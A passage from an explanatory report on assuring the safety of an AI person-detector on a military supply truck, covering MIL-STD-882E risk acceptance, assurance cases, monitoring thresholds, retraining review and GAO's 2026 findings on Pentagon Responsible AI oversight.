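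Siddique argues that qualifying the tool isn't enough, because existing rules treat its output as either correct or incorrect. A hazard list can be correct in every line and still discourage reviewers from looking further. Siddique therefore proposes qualifying the whole procedure, including who works first and how much time they get. This makes sense for hazard logs, but it seems less necessary for test cases that engineers can check independently.

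Any qualification would also apply only to a particular version of the model. The tool by Tetteh and colleagues records the model's version and settings, along with a digital fingerprint of every prompt and answer. These records help an auditor trace what happened, but rerunning the model with the same settings may not produce the same answer.

### GenAI.mil in standards work

The Department of Defense already offers its staff language models through a platform called GenAI.mil. In August 2026, Olness of the Defense Standardization Program Office briefed technical staff on using it for standards (*Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research*, 2026). A backup slide gives the prompt used to start creating the briefing.

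Engineers can upload a standard and ask the model to extract its requirements, compare two versions, or compare military vibration tests with their civil aviation equivalents. They can also connect the model to the War Data Platform, which holds maintenance and purchasing records. Other uses are still planned, such as software that detects parts that fail early and triggers a review of the relevant standard.

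Under the briefing's guidance, people remain fully accountable for engineering decisions. Before they change a requirement, they must search the original document for missing context, check the underlying data and have colleagues review the analysis. Olness considers false correlations more dangerous than invented text. For example, the model might attribute a part's failures to a standard when the real cause is a supplier problem. Engineers could then change the standard while the faulty parts kept arriving.

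The briefing doesn't cover hazard analysis and has no data on whether the platform makes systems safer. It also warns that a model working only from an uploaded document is limited to what that document contains. An engineer who uploaded MIL-STD-882E and asked what it requires for the truck's detector could get an accurate list of software tasks that omits training data, because the standard has no guidance on AI.

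## Who accepts the remaining risk, and on what evidence

Which official must accept the supply truck's residual risk depends on its level in the MIL-STD-882E matrix. Slides from NDIA (2014), the National Defense Industrial Association, quote the Department of Defense's 2013 rule on who may accept each level:

| Risk level | Who accepts it | Must a user representative formally agree? |
|---|---|---|
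| High | The Component Acquisition Executive, who runs purchasing for a whole military service or agency | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of a Program Executive Officer, who oversees a group of programs | Yes |
| Medium or Low | The program manager | No |

The last column comes from MIL-STD-882E, as quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. The user representative speaks for the troops who will use the system and takes part throughout its life, at every risk level. The middle column may be out of date, because the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) replaced the part of the acquisition rules that listed these officials. A program should check the current text.

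An acceptance covers only a particular configuration of the system in a particular environment, according to earlier NDIA slides. The truck might therefore need one acceptance for depot trials and another for convoys.

Safety credit can change who decides whether to accept the risk. In the first truck example, the risk is High without a detector, so the acquisition executive decides. If the program claims that its detector misses fewer than one person in 50, the risk becomes Serious and the decision moves down a level. If it claims fewer than one in 50,000, the decision falls to the program manager, who also has to deliver the truck on time and within budget. An inflated claim would therefore understate the risk and bypass the senior official who might have questioned it. One precaution would be to require the official who would decide if there were no detector to approve the credit.

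### Why there is no fixed limit

MIL-STD-882E sets no maximum on the risk that officials may accept. A single limit, such as one death per 10,000 soldiers a year, would suit military work badly. A risk that is reasonable for a truck carrying blood to a field hospital under fire may be reckless for one delivering office furniture. The official has to compare the danger of using the truck with the danger of not using it, which depends on the mission.

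The weakness of this approach is that the people who accept the risk often want the system, and the people exposed to the risk may have no say. The user representative speaks for soldiers, but nobody has to speak for a civilian crossing the road. A fixed limit would protect that civilian even if everyone making the decision wanted the truck.

### An assurance case for the detector

The official needs an argument as well as a risk level. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues propose a way to build one for military AI. Most of them worked in the Pentagon's AI office, but the framework is not a regulation.

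Developers first write down their claims, the evidence each claim needs and who will review it. They then test the system, fix what they find and test again until the reviewers accept the case. After fielding, they monitor the system and reassess it when something important changes. Developers can reuse existing safety and cybersecurity results as evidence, so they don't have to repeat tests for each office.

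Kapusta and colleagues take their definition of a mishap from MIL-STD-882E, but they drop the condition that the harm be unintended and count damage to the mission as harm. The case would then include a collision that an enemy causes on purpose and a false stop that delays a convoy without injuring anyone. The broader definition helps close the gap between safety and cybersecurity reviews.

Like MIL-STD-882E, the framework sets no acceptable level of risk or performance. Developers set those levels with the system's stakeholders, so they should do so before seeing the test results.

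The University of York's method AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, goes into more detail about the learned component. Engineers work through six stages and write part of the argument at each one:

1. **Scope.** State what the detector must do about a hazard that the truck's safety analysis has already identified.
2. **Safety requirements.** Turn that into measurable requirements for the model's accuracy and for its robustness to changes such as rain.
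3. **Data.** Show that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** Justify the choice of model and the way engineers trained it.
5. **Verification.** Test the model on data that its developers did not use.
6. **Deployment.** Show that the model still meets its requirements on the truck, with the real camera and computer.

AMLAS helps engineers justify trust in the model, and the 2025 framework covers the rest of the truck and its years in service. Neither defines an acceptable miss rate.

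An outline for the truck in a depot might look like this. It uses the accident rates from the earlier worked example, in which trucks without a detector strike 1,000 people in a million hours.

| Part of the case | Content for the truck |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector reduces serious accidents from 1,000 to no more than 30 in a million hours |
| Operating conditions | Inside one depot, at up to 15 kilometers per hour, in daylight, floodlight or rain, with a named version of the model and camera |
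| It acts when needed | 149 staged encounters without a miss in each of the three conditions, which support a miss rate below one in 50 |
| It does no harm otherwise | 30 hours of ordinary driving without a false stop, which support a rate below one every ten hours |
| Independence | The rangefinder and bumper switch have their own computer and power, and the detector can't block their commands |
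| Withdrawal | Agreed numbers of misses and false stops at which the program stops relying on the detector |

The figure of 30 accidents combines people the truck hits and accidents caused by false stops. Someone enters the truck's path once every 100 hours, the detector misses at most one person in 50, and the truck hits one in ten of those missed, which gives at most 20 accidents in a million hours. The truck also makes at most 100,000 false stops in that time. If one in 10,000 causes a serious accident, as in the earlier depot example, that adds at most ten.

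The 447 encounters would take about a week at one every five minutes. The weakest number in the case is the chance that a false stop causes an accident, which the tests don't measure. If that chance were one in 1,000, as in the worked example, the total would be 120 instead of 30. A reviewer should therefore ask where the estimate of that chance came from before asking for more encounters.

A team that must argue that its own system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The program could guard against this by asking someone outside the team to write the strongest case for rejecting the detector.

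### Whether to field an imperfect safeguard

The main argument for fielding the detector early is that trucks will keep hitting people while engineers improve it. The F-16's ground-avoidance system, which worked by the early 1990s, shows how many aircraft can be lost during a delay. The Air Force counted 12 F-16s saved from 2014 to 2022, or about 1.5 a year. At that rate, the system would have saved another 30 if it had been in use for the two decades before. This estimate is rough because the size of the fleet changed and the early version may not have been ready for every aircraft.

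The same reasoning can help a program decide how long to test the truck. A fleet of ten trucks that each drive 2,000 hours a year would strike 20 people a year without the detector and, at the 2.45 percent miss rate from the worked example, about 0.5 with it. The table shows how many people the detector would have kept the trucks from striking during each test.

| Claim to test: the detector misses fewer than | Length of test | Avoidable accidents during the test |
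|---|---|---|
| 1 person in 50 | Under two working days | About 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About six weeks | About 2 |
| 1 in 50,000 | About six years | About 117 |

Two days of testing would do little harm and could reveal a detector that barely works. Six years of testing would lead to many more deaths than the extra certainty could prevent. But the table is based on the assumption that the detector works about as well as the program expects, which the tests have to establish.

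Opponents of early fielding can point out that the benefit is unproven. The detector may make so many false stops in a real depot that it causes more accidents than it prevents. Engineers can check this at little risk by running the detector disconnected from the brake and counting how often it would have stopped the truck. Ten trucks would complete 30 hours of driving in one morning, but this would test the detector only in that morning's weather.

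Another objection is that the program may remove an existing safeguard to pay for the new one. Suppose the 20 accidents a year happen even though soldiers called ground guides walk ahead of the trucks, and the guides prevent nine accidents in ten. Without guides or a detector, the trucks would strike 200 people a year. If a detector that misses 2.45 percent of people replaced the guides, the trucks would strike about 5. But if an opponent could defeat the detector in a tenth of encounters, it would miss 12.2 percent of people and the trucks would strike about 24, more than the 20 struck with guides alone. If the program kept the guides and added a detector, even one that missed half of all people would prevent ten accidents a year.

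Commanders may also send the trucks into conditions they used to avoid. If the fleet starts driving in fog, where people enter its path five times as often and the detector misses 30 percent of them, it would strike 30 people a year, more than before the program bought the detector.

Despite these objections, the argument from delay still justifies adding the detector, but only to trucks that keep their other safeguards and go to the same places as before. Using the detector to replace the guides or to drive in fog needs separate evidence. In the meantime, the program can install it as an extra safeguard without lowering the assessed risk to account for it, as long as its false stops do little harm.

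| Question | Evidence in favor of fielding | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Does the detector prevent more accidents than it causes? | Near misses fall on trucks with a detector but not on the others | False stops cause injuries or rear-end collisions |
| Do the other safeguards remain? | Guides still walk ahead, and the speed limit is the same | The budget counts on savings from fewer guides |
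| Do the conditions stay the same? | Driving records show the same routes, speeds and weather | Trucks start to work in fog or on crowded roads |

The program can get good evidence on the first question while it installs the detectors. It probably can't equip all ten trucks at once, so it can draw lots to choose the first five and compare the two groups over the same weeks. If the detector made no difference and both groups drove equally often, each near miss would be equally likely to involve either group, and the chance that five in a row would involve trucks without a detector would be 1 in 32. The comparison would not reveal risk compensation that affected both groups equally.

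### Monitoring the detector in service

For each version of the detector, the program should record demands, misses, false stops, hours driven and driving conditions. False stops are easy to count because the truck brakes and someone can watch the video to see why, but misses are harder because the detector logs nothing when it misses someone.

The program therefore has to find misses another way. It can save the video whenever the rangefinder, bumper switch or operator stops the truck but the detector has not detected anyone. Soldiers can report near misses, and people can review a random sample of the remaining video. Some misses will still escape all these checks, so the recorded miss rate will probably be too low.

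Accidents alone would reveal a problem slowly. The ten trucks together drive 20,000 hours a year and meet about 200 people in their path. At the claimed limit of one miss in 50, the detector would miss four people a year, and the fleet would strike someone about once every two and a half years. If the miss rate rose to one in ten, the detector would miss 20 people a year, but the fleet would still strike only about two.

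A threshold based on misses, such as eight in 200 demands, would work sooner. If the true miss rate were one in 50, the program would have slightly less than a 5 percent chance of reaching that threshold. If the rate were one in ten, the program would typically record eight misses within five months.

When the threshold is reached, the program should withdraw the detector's safety credit, for example by restoring a lower speed limit or bringing back the ground guides. It should leave the detector on, since a detector that misses one person in ten still catches nine. Switching it off makes sense only when false stops do more harm than the detector prevents. At a miss rate of one in ten, that would take about nine false stops an hour in the depot, where one false stop in 10,000 causes a serious accident. In a convoy where one in 100 does, it would take only one false stop every 11 hours.

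The number of misses alone may not reveal a new weakness. If the detector misses two soldiers in the same new camouflage, the total is far below eight, but the shared cause suggests the detector will keep missing people dressed like that. The program should withdraw the credit around soldiers in that camouflage at once and collect images of them for training.

### Review after retraining

Kapusta and colleagues treat retraining as a modification to the system, which someone has to request and reviewers have to approve. The program also has to check that each vehicle runs the right version. They call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies an unexpected risk.

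An acceptance applies to a particular configuration, so the program has to check whether it still covers the retrained model. If every update had to go back to a senior official, engineers might put off training the detector to recognize new camouflage. The program and the official could agree in advance which changes need a new acceptance. A model that passes tests on the old recordings and a new set of staged encounters might need only the program manager's approval if the conditions of use stay the same. If the new model raises the risk level, or the program wants to use it in snow, the decision should go back to the official.

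MIL-STD-882E also requires an official to accept the revised risk when evidence shows that it is lower than expected.

### What GAO found in 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026) reviews how the Department of Defense applies its Responsible AI policy. The policy's six tenets, from a May 2021 memo, cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

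Officials said the requirements for four of the ten projects were not aligned with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from NPR. For three of the ten, officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that officials for the other seven expected monitoring. Officials had identified operational risks in six projects and none in the other four.

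The four projects with no identified risks may be as worrying as the three with uncertain monitoring, because a team that has found no risks in a battlefield AI system may not have looked yet. Some of the projects were still at an early stage, which could explain some of these answers.

The survey is weak evidence about the whole department, and GAO warned against generalizing from it. It covered ten projects, while officials knew of 378 in February 2026. It also ran from June to August 2025, before the department's latest AI strategy, so it can't measure that strategy's effects. A project could also have sound safety requirements under MIL-STD-882E that don't match the tenets, which have less force than a department instruction.

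GAO also found that few people were available to help. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI remained unfinished. A council where parts of the department could share solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of those parts said they had problems during that time that more collaboration could have helped solve. With the cuts at the weapons testing office as well, a program may struggle to find independent reviewers for its assurance case.

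### Policy and safety evidence

The department's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first. In a speech that month, Defense Secretary Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment." He was applying the argument from delay to all military AI. That argument justifies skipping the six-year test of the truck, but it is a poor reason to skip the two-day test, which would cause little delay.

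The strategy also calls for measuring how new AI affects the mission, according to GAO. For the truck, a measure such as deliveries per day would reflect deliveries lost to false stops but not the number of people the detector missed. The department is also to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A program can still keep the truck out of snow because it has no evidence that the detector works there, since this is a safety limit rather than a supplier's restriction on military use.

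Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, doesn't apply to an unarmed truck, but it matters for software meant to stop an autonomous weapon from firing at civilians. The January 2023 edition requires realistic testing, further testing after changes and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. It also requires weapons to allow appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. An operator who doesn't know that a detector fails in smoke, for example, can't judge when to distrust it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that such judgment depends on understanding a system's limits through development, testing and training.

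The Pentagon moved its AI office under its research and engineering chief in August 2025, and the office has since become the Department of War Super Intelligence Office. Existing programs continue under the new name, according to Soldier Systems (2026).

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed but had done neither by October 22, according to KJZZ. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations, including defining responsibilities for its AI work. Senator Jack Reed has called on Congress to set clearer rules for military AI, and in September he and two other senators wrote that the department might be putting rapid adoption ahead of effective governance. More staff and clearer responsibilities would make it easier to review a safeguard, but each program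 would still have to set its own thresholds for misses and false stops.
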